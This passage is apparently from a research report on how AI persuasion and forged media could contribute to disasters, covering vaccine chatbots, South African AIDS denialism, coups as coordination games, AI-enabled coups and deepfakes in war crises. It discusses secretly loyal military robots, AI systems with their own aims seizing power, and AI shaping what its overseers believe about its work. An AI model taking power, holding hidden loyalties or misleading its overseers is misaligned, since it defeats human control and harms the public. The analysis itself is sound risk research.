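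In some other trials, people did act on their intentions. The same paper cites recent randomised trials in China in which chatbots increased the uptake of pneumococcal vaccination and the completion of HIV self-tests. The difference may be how easy it was to act, since doing an HIV test at home takes less effort than an appointment for a child.

Evidence on chatbots that argue against vaccines is harder to get, because a researcher would have to make some parents less willing to vaccinate their children and then hope to reverse the effect. Loomba's trial did something similar with static posts about a vaccine that was not yet available. The HPV result suggests that a chatbot adds little to existing text, and anti-vaccine text is already plentiful, so anti-vaccine chatbots might do little additional harm. But parents may be more likely to act on a decision against a vaccine than on one in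 favour, because refusing takes no further effort and vaccinating a child means booking an appointment and keeping it.

A chatbot can spread health misinformation without anyone instructing it to. Worried parents may ask it about a story they have seen, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could tell them they are right to worry. The flagged falsehoods on Facebook had a limited effect because they reached relatively few people, but a chatbot would not be limited in this way.

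### A president who doubted the cause of AIDS

The estimates so far all involve many people each making a small decision, but in South Africa the government made the decision that mattered. Thabo Mbeki, who became president in 1999, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and invited scientists who denied it to join an advisory panel alongside mainstream experts. His government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs, including those that stop mothers from passing the virus to their babies, at a time when millions of South Africans had HIV.

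In 2008, Chigwedere and colleagues estimated how many people died because of the delay. They compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated, and concluded that the shortfall had caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. Even at the low end, that is dozens of times the Canadian toll.

The estimate measures the effect of a policy, so, as with refusers, it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Some delay would probably have happened even if President Mbeki had accepted the science, because the drugs were expensive at first, the health service was weak in many areas, and he had political reasons to be suspicious of Western drug companies so soon after apartheid. But the comparison was with what was feasible in South Africa, so it already makes some allowance for cost and capacity, and other governments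 in the region with fewer resources moved faster.

The denialists persuaded a president, and patients who wanted treatment and had never heard of the denialists died because the clinics had no drugs. To cause the same loss by persuading patients, they would have had to talk hundreds of thousands of sick people, one at a time, into refusing drugs that could save them, despite their doctors' advice and the evidence of neighbours who recovered.

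Measuring average effects on the public is therefore as little help here as it is for a plot that needs only one technician. An AI system that ministers consult in private would reach decision-makers without having to persuade anyone else, but it is only a guess that it would mislead them more effectively than the denialists misled Mbeki.

Other people in South Africa could eventually overrule him. Activists sued the government over the drug that protects newborns, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make it available. The national treatment programme began later, after further pressure from campaigners and within the governing party.

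## Winning over soldiers, officials and elites in a seizure of power

Thabo Mbeki already held office when the AIDS denialists reached him, so they had to convince only one man. Someone who wants to seize office needs thousands of people to obey, most of whom cannot know about the plan beforehand. A general may order tanks to surround the presidential palace, but he needs the crews to drive them there and other garrisons to stay in their barracks. By the following week, he also needs judges, tax collectors and bank managers to accept his orders as the government's.

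*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. Most coups are bloodless, so few would cause enough harm on the day to come near OpenAI's thresholds. The larger harm comes afterwards, through civil war or rulers whom nobody can remove. A coup in Bangladesh in 1975, for example, set off 25 years of violence.

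Plotters who hold every important building can still fail if people don't cooperate with them. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, describes soldiers in Ghana who took power but eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy with their rule.

### Joining the winning side

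For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled the known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed Ghanaian officers who had been on either side of several coups. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of these officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they chose the side they expected to win.

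Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains this as a situation where each person has a reason to do whatever the others are doing. A government can survive even when its army dislikes it, because each officer expects his colleagues to arrest him if he rebels. He is right because they all expect the same of one another. Plotters therefore try to change what officers expect.

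Davidson, who finds the theory fairly convincing, described to Filan how coup plotters do this. They capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them and the old government has fallen. They avoid claims that listeners would know were false, such as that the whole country has always backed them. Then they occupy a few well-known buildings, and each hour without visible resistance makes the announcement easier to believe. They may also call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has already agreed. A general who has agreed to nothing sees that nobody objects, so he stays quiet too. Davidson thinks that a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because those soldiers could not safely find out how many others agreed with them.

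Singh argues that coup plotters need the right message as well as a transmitter, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of his book by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz. His evidence is Hugo Chávez's attempt to overthrow Venezuela's government in the 1990s. Chávez had widespread support, but Singh thinks he failed because his side's message was garbled.

An older account, Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup D'État*, first published in the 1960s, treats a coup more like a military operation. It stresses secrecy, speed, good intelligence and the tactical skill to seize key points before the government can react. Singh objects that both sides want to govern the country, so they hesitate to wreck it, and the losing side usually flees or surrenders. The two accounts overlap, though. Luttwak's preface to a recent edition describes guns "as an aid to persuasion",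 and speed and secrecy help a bluff as much as an assault, because they leave officers little time to check what their colleagues are doing.

### A hundred officers

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of why some crowds riot and others don't also shows how a bluff can work. Suppose each of 100 officers has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must have joined a coup before he will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first officer joins unprompted, the second joins because one has, the third because two have, and eventually all 100 join.

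If one officer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on to 99. The first officer still joins, but the coup ends there because every other officer needs at least two others to join before him. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of the officers' loyalties would hardly distinguish an army about to revolt from one with a single rebel.

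A false rumour can revive the coup. If every officer believes that two colleagues have already joined, the first officer and the two whose threshold is 2 all join. Three have now actually joined, which is enough for the officer whose threshold is 3, and the others follow one by one. The rumour is false when the officers hear it but true by the time anyone can check. It changes what the officers believe about one another but leaves their thresholds the same.

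Real armies probably have wider gaps. The last two rows of the table assume that nobody except the first officer will move until at least ten have.

| Thresholds | What the officers believe at the start | How many join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Nobody has joined | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | Nobody has joined | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | Two have joined | 100 |
| 0, then ten officers at 10, then 11 … 99 | Two have joined | 1 |
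| 0, then ten officers at 10, then 11 … 99 | Ten have joined | 100 |

To close the wider gap without lying, the first officer would have to recruit nine colleagues in secret. Under the invented odds from the recruiter's dilemma, he has a 67% chance of getting each recruit before somebody reports him, so he would succeed less than 3% of the time. A broadcast that claims ten supporters reaches everyone at once, and an officer who reports it tells the government nothing new.

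The experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence about this kind of influence, because they measured changes in political opinions, which the officers Singh studied claimed to have set aside. The finding that effects fade within months is not reassuring, because the belief has to last only until the next few officers act.

But AI's advantage in private conversation may be worth less here than it was in those experiments. When a general speaks on national radio, each officer knows that the others have heard him, and so can guess how they will react. An officer talking privately with a chatbot can't easily know what the others have heard. AI might be more useful for forging hundreds of messages that seem to come from friends in other units, each reporting that the sender's unit has joined the rebels. This is a guess, and a cautious officer could expose the forgeries by calling his friends.

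### How often coups succeed

About half of recorded coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) left the plotters in power for at least a week. Singh lists 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Attempts have become less frequent since the mid-1960s, and they were never common in most places. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of Powell and Thyne's data, counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about 4 per 100 country-years. Attempts still occur, and Powell has provisionally added one in Niger on 29 August 2026.

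Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when the plotters hold higher ranks. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) divides plotters slightly differently and covers 1950 to 2017. It found that "elite officers", who belong to both the political and military leadership, succeeded in 76.4% of their 191 attempts, while "combat officers", mostly from the middle and lower ranks, succeeded in 29% of their 286.

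Singh argues that coups led by generals succeed more often because generals have the connections to control what other officers hear, and because their claim to have already won is easier to believe. In a review titled *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. However, Singh describes majors and colonels as the people in charge of the fighting units, so they should do better than generals if firepower decided coups. But a general can order a colonel to move, and that authority doesn't depend on bluffing, so the success rates can't show which explanation is right.

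The other statistical support for Singh's theory is that the outcomes of a country's past coup attempts predict the outcomes of later ones. According to *Coups and regimes*, none of Venezuela's 13 attempts succeeded, while nine of Haiti's 13 did. Officers who remember failures may expect the next attempt to fail and so refuse to join it. Rabinowitz is not convinced, because officers could just as easily blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters and follow a new leader they respect.

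These rates limit the gains from better persuasion once a coup has begun. Perfect persuasion could multiply the success rate of elite officers by at most 1.3 and that of combat officers by at most 3.4. If AI had made a major's bluff as convincing as a general's, so that combat officers succeeded as often as elite officers, there would have been about 136 more successful coups between 1950 and 2017, or two a year, an increase of 59%. That is a generous upper limit, because some of the generals' advantage is surely real authority.

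There may be more room for persuasion earlier, when a few conspirators have to find one another. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never led to an open attempt, partly because governments invent such plots to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies between 1945 and 2023, but most abandoned conspiracies probably remain secret.

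Persuasion might not change the success rate of coups. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the rate stays near one-half because plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. If so, a tool that made bluffing easier might prompt plotters who would have waited to go ahead, increasing the number of attempts without changing the success rate.

### Madrid, Moscow, Ankara and Seoul

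On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards took Spain's parliament hostage, while General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters had to win over the commanders of the other military regions, so they told them that King Juan Carlos approved. The claim was plausible to men who had served under Franco, many of whom disliked the new democracy. The king telephoned the commanders to tell them it was untrue. Shortly after one the next morning, he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. Tejero surrendered later that day.

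The commanders' hesitation fits Singh's theory, but how much the king's word mattered to them suggests that they acted on loyalty as well as expectations. Orbach makes the same point about Japan in February 1936, when junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and some undecided generals began to think the rebels would win. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and even officers who sympathised with it could not defy a man they considered divine. Orbach also criticises Singh for starting his data in 1950, after the Tokyo rebellion, and for taking seven of his eight detailed cases from Ghana. Even in Ghana, according to The Strategy Bridge, plotters who had gained control of the messages in 1967 failed when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them.

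The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow already included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They detained President Gorbachev and announced that he was ill. They still had to make sure soldiers would obey an order to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out with far fewer armed men.

Yeltsin's side told the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men and that their troops were deserting in large numbers. The vice-president reinforced this message when his hands trembled at a televised press conference. According to Orbach, who draws on Singh's research, this extensive misinformation campaign made the plotters themselves almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, so they called off the attack at the last moment and the coup collapsed. False messages about what soldiers will do can therefore also stop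 a coup, and better tools for deception would help whichever side used them well.

The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 failed even though the plotters did much of what Singh's theory recommends. They had to win over the rest of the army, including its most senior commanders, and they seized the state broadcaster to announce that the military had taken power. But the captured chief of the general staff refused to endorse them, and President Erdoğan, who was still free, spoke to the nation by video call from a mobile phone. The opposition parties condemned the coup and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that one broadcast can no longer decide a coup's outcome in a country with many television channels and social media, and Luttwak takes the same view of the radio station. Orbach also thinks Singh was wrong to dismiss street protests.

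The crowds may have mattered because they showed soldiers that the coup was unfinished. In that case the theory still holds, but it has to include civilians as well as soldiers. In *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed*, Aslan (2020) compares the 2016 attempt with three earlier ones by officers acting without their superiors. The 1960 attempt succeeded and those of 1962 and 1963 failed, and Aslan finds that coordination helps to explain all four outcomes.

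South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, saying he had to protect the country from pro-North Korean forces. Powell and Thyne would not count this as a coup attempt, because they exclude leaders who try to extend their own power. But Yoon still needed cooperation, particularly from the soldiers and police he sent to the National Assembly, which could legally cancel martial law by a majority vote.

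Some members climbed fences to get in, and within three hours the 190 present, out of 300, had voted unanimously to end martial law. Commanders later testified that they were ordered to drag the members out, but the troops never used enough force to prevent the vote. Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement. His message had given soldiers a reason to obey but no sign that others would, whereas any soldier with a phone could see from the vote that the country's legislators opposed Yoon. Legal scruples probably mattered too, and it is hard to say how many soldiers would have obeyed if they had thought Yoon was winning.

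More eloquent writing would probably not have saved any of these attempts. The Spanish plotters lacked the king's support and the Turkish plotters lacked the chief of staff's, and no wording could have won it for them. A convincing imitation of the king's voice might have kept some commanders on the Spanish plotters' side for an hour or two, until the king telephoned them.

### Doubts about a real video in Gabon

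Suspicion of forgery can also affect a coup, even if nobody has forged anything. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and spent the following weeks abroad, out of public view. At New Year the government released a video address to show that he was recovering. He looked stiff and odd, and some opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake (footage fabricated by AI). On 7 January 2019 a few junior soldiers seized the state radio station, said that the address had strengthened their doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, and called on the public to rise up. Loyal forces ended the attempt within hours.

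Later analysis found no good evidence that the video was fake, and Bongo eventually returned to public life. It is also doubtful that the video caused the coup attempt, since Bongo really had been seriously ill and his stiffness was worrying whether or not the footage was genuine. Still, the episode suggests that a government can lose one of its best defences. A leader can counter a rumour of his death or capture by appearing on screen, as Erdoğan did, but only if soldiers trust what they see. Orbach predicted in 2017 that each side in future coups would try to make the other's news look fake.

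The doubts about the video won the soldiers few allies. The commander of Bongo's presidential guard led the coup that removed him in August 2023, as one would expect from the figures on rank.

### If soldiers and officials are machines

Most of the attempts described so far failed at least partly because people would not go along with them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who now refuse.

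Davidson told Filan that AI makes "executive coups" noticeably more plausible. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela. The leader depends on many other people, and to keep their support he has to justify each move and avoid anything they would find repugnant. If AI systems could do officials' jobs and follow his instructions with fewer qualms, he would not need to persuade them. He would also gain an advantage in political manoeuvring if he could keep equally powerful AI from his opponents.

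The report's most extreme case is a robot that can fully replace a soldier. American troops are strongly committed to the constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, which makes it very hard for a president to use them against it. Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots to just obey the president. Someone could also program the robots to be secretly loyal to him. Davidson says a tenth of the robots might be enough if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, because then nobody would oppose them.

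In the threshold model, obedient machines could matter long before they replace a whole army. Consider the version where no officer except the first will move until ten have. If machines replace any ten of the others, they join at once, the remaining officers see that at least ten have moved, and all 100 end up on the plotters' side without anyone lying. This assumes that officers would treat a machine's defection like a colleague's. They might instead be outraged and fight.

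In Davidson's scenario, persuasion matters less during the coup, and more of it happens beforehand. A plotter would have to deceive, recruit or replace the people who write the machines' instructions about whom to obey, test the systems and approve their purchase. There might be dozens of these people instead of thousands of soldiers. The recruiter's dilemma would apply each time the plotter approached one of them, as it does when plotters look for a chemist, although a plotter who is already head of state could appoint people he trusts. Some of the persuasion might not look like part of a plot. A government could truthfully argue that robots would save soldiers' lives without saying whom the robots would obey.

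One objection is that a new ruler needs more than soldiers. Davidson's own example of Ghana suggests that the ruler must also keep the economy and public services running. Davidson answers that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who run them too, but that would require far more capable and widespread systems than a few loyal military units would.

Capozza argues from his model that arms, command and closeness to the centre of power decide coups, and that additional numbers contribute nothing. If so, a large robot army would add little to a plotter's chances, and the danger would lie in who commands the few machines nearest the palace. A government could reduce the risk by keeping human guards in those few places, but the danger could arrive well before mass automation.

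A third objection is that the plotter might not end up in charge. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post for the report *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and cannot easily use people to control them. If the systems had aims of their own, the attempt would make it very easy for them to take power. This risk might deter a sensible plotter who believed in it, but he would have to notice it in advance, and the systems he consulted about it might be the ones that posed the risk.

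## Fabricated media in military and diplomatic crises

A forged broadcast can help a coup because officers have to choose sides before they can check whether it is true. Governments in a military crisis sometimes also have to act before they can check a report, and forgeries have become easy to make. In 2026, a digital media researcher told BBC Verify journalist Copeland that within minutes, AI tools can produce war footage that used to require professional video production.

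False material could make a crisis worse in three ways. It could deceive a leader or commander into acting. It could anger a public so much that its leaders find it hard to back down. And once people know that forgeries are common, they may dismiss a genuine warning.

### Leaders and soldiers as targets

The clearest case of an official acting on a false story involved no AI. On 20 December 2016, according to NDTV, the website AWD News published an invented threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. The story named the wrong man as Israel's minister, according to NTI, a group that works on nuclear risks. Three days after it appeared, Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". The Times of Israel reports that Israel's defence ministry denied the story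 the next day, and that a former Pakistani ambassador criticised Asif for not consulting the foreign ministry. Asif deleted the tweet. *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage*, by Kumleben and Woolley (2020), concludes that he suffered nothing worse than embarrassment.

President Trump, by his own account, made the kind of check that Asif skipped. The United States and Israel began a war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and by the next day people were sharing footage supposedly showing the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in flames. PolitiFact (2026) rated the claim false on 2 March. Two weeks later, Anews' *Trump claims videos of burning USS ship, Middle East buildings are AI-generated* (2026) reported Trump's account that he saw such footage and phoned a general, who told him that nobody had fired at the ship. It is unclear when Trump saw the footage or whether it was the clip that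 PolitiFact had checked. The general could answer because the navy can contact its ships through channels that a forger on social media does not control.

In December 2025, a fake, AI-generated news report showed a journalist describing a coup in France led by an unnamed colonel. Euronews' *Ein Putsch in Frankreich?* (2025) reports that the video drew 13 million views and that an African counterpart wrote to President Macron to say he was very worried. Facebook told Macron that the video broke none of its rules. The video's maker was a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who hoped to earn advertising money and made seven euros, according to Modern Ghana's *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets*. He deleted it after French journalists contacted him.

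Fabricated media can also target soldiers. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a fake video showed Ukraine's President Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their arms. Hackers put the message on the website and on-screen news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 (Snopes, *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack*, 2022). Ukraine's army had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a video, and Zelensky posted a denial the same day, according to Euronews (2022). There is no sign that any unit surrendered because of the video.

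That failure is only partly reassuring. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2022) attributed it to the poor quality of the fake and the speed of Zelensky's reply, and deepfakes have since improved. A unit that had lost contact with its headquarters might have heard the order and missed the denial. Later attempts have been modest, though. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin channels circulated fake videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, which drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Lawmakers don't command troops, and no official is known to have acted on the videos.

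### The race between decision and rebuttal

The harm a forgery does depends partly on whether a rebuttal arrives before the decision. Suppose that both happen at random times, and that the chance of either one happening in the next minute stays the same however long people have already waited. Times of this kind are called exponentially distributed. If D is the average time to a decision and R the average time to a rebuttal, decisions arrive at a rate of 1/D and rebuttals at a rate of 1/R. The chance that the decision comes first is its share of the combined rate:

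P(decision first) = (1/D) / (1/D + 1/R) = R / (R + D)

If a rebuttal comes after 2 hours on average and a decision after 24, the chance that the decision comes first is 2/26, or 8%. If the decision takes 10 minutes on average, the chance is 92%.

| Average time to rebuttal | Decision in 10 minutes | Decision in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (a call to someone who knows) | 17% | 0.1% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 8% |
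| 24 hours | 99% | 50% |

The exponential assumption matters a great deal for slow decisions, because it allows a government that usually takes a day to occasionally decide in an hour. If every decision took exactly 24 hours, a rebuttal that takes 2 hours on average would arrive too late only once in about 160,000 cases. If every decision took exactly 10 minutes, the rebuttal would still arrive too late 92% of the time. Nearly all of the 8% for slow decisions therefore comes from unusually fast ones.

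The model also assumes that somebody starts on a rebuttal at once. The story that fooled Asif was online for three days before he replied, and Israel denied it only after his reply had made it widely known. A false message sent privately to one commander might never prompt a public denial, because nobody who knows the truth would see it. Governments also need staff to find and rebut false stories. A March policy brief by FDD (2026), an American advocacy think tank, argues that cuts to offices at the FBI, the State Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have greatly weakened the US government's ability to counter foreign influence operations.

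Even when a leader decides before a rebuttal arrives, the forgery may not affect the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forgery reaches the leader in one crisis in ten, convinces him half the time, and then changes his decision one time in twenty if he decides before a rebuttal. With an average of 24 hours to decide, his chance of deciding before a rebuttal is 0.08, so the forgery changes the outcome of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.05 of all crises, or about 1 in 5,000. With 10 minutes, it changes about 1 in 430. A forgery that always convinced him would double the risk in either case, while cutting the decision time from 24 hours to 10 minutes multiplies it by 12.

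### What officials could check in 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983, Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge satellite warnings that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then several more. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and Soviet ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later admitted that he had not been sure. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

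On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin, whose aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating.

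The officer's knowledge of what an attack should look like served as a check in 1983, as did continued tracking in 1995. Advance notice should have prevented the 1995 alarm, but poor communication inside the Russian government made it ineffective. In both cases the useful information arrived fast enough because it came from equipment and training rather than from the press.

A forged video might have made the satellite alarm more convincing, though it would not have changed the radar readings. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because nothing else corroborated it. Realistic footage of missiles leaving their silos would have given him a second, apparently independent sign of an attack. Such a forgery would be most dangerous in the few minutes after a real malfunction, and a forger would need luck or knowledge of the malfunction to release it then.

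Warnings to the public have weaker checks. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to cancel it fully. Kumleben and Woolley note that the governor needed 15 minutes just to log in to Twitter. They worry that North Korean hackers could trigger a similar alert and follow it with false posts to prolong the panic.

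### Fakes that reach millions

On 8 May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, a video circulated in which the Pakistani military's chief spokesman appeared to admit losing two fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a December 2024 press conference and found that the voice was probably AI-generated. At least four Indian news outlets, including the Times of India, reported the admission as fact and later removed or rewrote their stories. A post quoted in The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* warned the same day that the video seemed to have been altered. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) fully debunked it at 1:15 the next afternoon. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* found no statement by the Indian government or army that India had shot down the jets, so the video seems to have deceived newsrooms but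 not officials.

It is hard to tell whether believing this video would have made Indians more or less eager to fight. It might have encouraged them to press their advantage or satisfied them that they had won, and the fake spokesman also appealed for dialogue. The effect of many fakes from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran is similarly unclear. Most of them exaggerated Iran's success, which could have led Iranians to demand more attacks or allowed Iran's government to claim revenge and stop.

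BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reports that the three most viewed fake videos of the June 2025 conflict together had more than 100 million views within about a week of the first strikes. Some users asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whether videos were real, and it repeatedly identified an AI-generated video of missile trucks leaving a mountain as real. Iranian state media shared an AI image of a downed Israeli jet, and Israel's military posted old footage of missile attacks as if it were new. There is no evidence that officials on either side ordered an attack because of this false material.

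During the 2026 war with Iran, fakes that BBC Verify examined gathered hundreds of millions of views, according to Copeland. A false claim that Iran had struck Dubai's Burj Khalifa reached 2.2 million views before fact-checkers exposed it. NewsGhana's *AI Fake War Videos Flood Social Media as Iran Conflict Escalates* also reports that one person in Pakistan renamed 31 hacked accounts the day before the first strikes and used them to spread AI war videos. X responded by cutting off advertising income for users who repeatedly post such videos without a label. Debunked fakes can resurface. An AI video of a burning American carrier, online since at least March, was circulating again in September, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). In November, Lead Stories exposed a fake video of damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge the same day the attack supposedly happened.

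Leaders can add to the confusion. At the end of August 2026, Trump posted an AI video that appeared to show American strikes on Iran's Kharg Island that had not taken place. *Trump Shares AI Video* (Walker, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether he thought the video was real. An Iranian officer who saw it on the president's account would have had some reason to take it seriously. In October, after riots in France, Macron complained that foreign leaders had repeated AI-generated material "sometimes with credulity", according to The Straits Times' *Macron slams ‘stupid’ comments based on AI videos by leaders*. He named nobody and had an obvious interest in blaming fakes for criticism of his government.

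Some leaders use fabrications they don't believe. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao et al., 2023) gives the example of SS officers in Polish uniforms who seized a German radio station in 1939 as a pretext for invading Poland. It also mentions the fake quotations from Qatar's emir that hackers spread in 2017, after which several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar. A rebuttal does little to stop a government that wants a pretext, and can help only by reaching the people whose support that government needs.

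### Real warnings that people dismiss

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing about 170 people according to Iranian authorities. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that investigators later confirmed the photograph was authentic. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* uses the term "liar's dividend", coined by law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, for the benefit a guilty leader gets from such doubts.

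Doubt can also put people in danger before an attack. Alimardani and Rigot report that during the June 2025 war many people in Tehran didn't know whether to believe Israel's evacuation notices. The notices were often vague or arrived at night during an internet blackout, and fake emergency alerts circulated alongside them. If a real warning comes 30 minutes before a strike and confirming it takes 2 hours on average, then under the same exponential assumption only 22% of those who wait for confirmation would get it in time. Waiting for confirmation, which is a good rule for a general who could start a war, is therefore a bad one for a family that could simply leave the building.

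It is unclear how much of this doubt AI causes. Alimardani and Rigot trace much of it to decades of lies by the Iranian state, and they offer examples rather than counts. In 2005, long before realistic deepfakes, Connecticut mistakenly ordered the whole state to evacuate, but the order wasn't credible, so almost nobody left.

AI makes it harder for leaders to dispel doubt by appearing on camera. *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that when Israel's Prime Minister Netanyahu gave an address in March 2026 to disprove rumours of his death, people claimed the address was AI-generated. Gabon's president had met similar suspicion over a genuine video seven years earlier. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* found that Netanyahu's official account also used AI to give him a voice in Farsi, urging Iranians to overthrow their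 government. A government that publishes synthetic speech by its own leader gives people a reason to doubt his later messages, including any offer to stop fighting.

### Experiments and war games

Most experiments on forged video have measured damage to politicians rather than decisions in a crisis. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), a study of 2,085 people, found that fake videos suggesting a scandal hurt a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage. Another experiment, described by PsyPost, showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political address or a manipulated one, and surveyed them three times in a week. The fakes hurt the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. If fakes damage foreign leaders' reputations in the same way, some of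 the anger at those leaders may remain even when a rebuttal arrives before a decision is made.

Leaders may not need video to win support for a war. Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence* summarises a study of 261 manifestos from real conflicts, in which leaders often described their own attacks as defence. The researchers showed manifestos to two groups, of 252 and 312 people, and gave them to ChatGPT 2,162 times. Both the people and the chatbot readily accepted the false accounts, and support for the leaders rose. To increase that support, a forged video would have to persuade people more than a leader's verbal lies already do.

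War games come closer to actual decisions, but two related projects were not designed to isolate the effect of a forgery. In the International Crisis War Game, described in *Wargames as Data* (2023), nuclear and cyber experts play a national security cabinet for three hours. The researchers vary the scenario to learn whether cyberattacks on nuclear command systems change what the teams do with nuclear weapons. King's College London ran simulations in 2019 and 2020 on whether social media can escalate a conflict, the first with three groups of master's students. A game in which half the teams received a forged video and had ten minutes to respond would measure a forgery's effect much more directly.

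### Whether a video could start a war

Governments have many reasons to escalate that are unrelated to what people see online, such as territory, security and their own survival, and they can learn what has happened from their intelligence services. The fakes of 2025 and 2026 in the wars with Iran and between India and Pakistan spread after the fighting had started, so they cannot have caused it. In 1939, the SS needed only costumes and a radio station to stage a pretext for invading Poland, because Hitler had already decided to invade. On this view, better forgeries would mainly help leaders justify choices they have already made.

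The best reply is that this reasoning assumes there is time to check. A leader with a day to decide can ask his intelligence services, but a commander who thinks a missile is ten minutes away may have to act on the information he has. The record of exposed fakes may also mislead, because a forgery sent privately to one officer would be much less likely to become public. Some leaders also bypass their own advisers. During Britain's 2017 election, according to a former Labour official cited by Kumleben and Woolley, party staff spent about £5,000 on advertisements aimed at their own leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and his aides. The advertisements were meant to convince him that the campaign was following his instructions.

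However, short decision times do not make a forgery enough to escalate a crisis. Officials who watch for missiles have the least time, but they rely mainly on sensors rather than social media. Political leaders who follow the news on their phones are the most exposed to forgeries, but they usually have time to call someone and check. A forgery is therefore most likely to be decisive when a field commander has lost normal communications or a leader acts before asking.

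For most other targets, a more realistic video would add little, because the check doesn't depend on how the video looks. AI could help an attacker more by imitating the person the target calls to check. To deceive Trump about the carrier in this way, a forger would have had to intercept his call and answer it in the general's voice.

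## Persuading the people who oversee AI

President Trump could check a video of a burning aircraft carrier by phoning a general. Someone who doubts what an AI system has done may have no such independent source, because much of the available information comes from the system's own account of its work or from another model with similar training.

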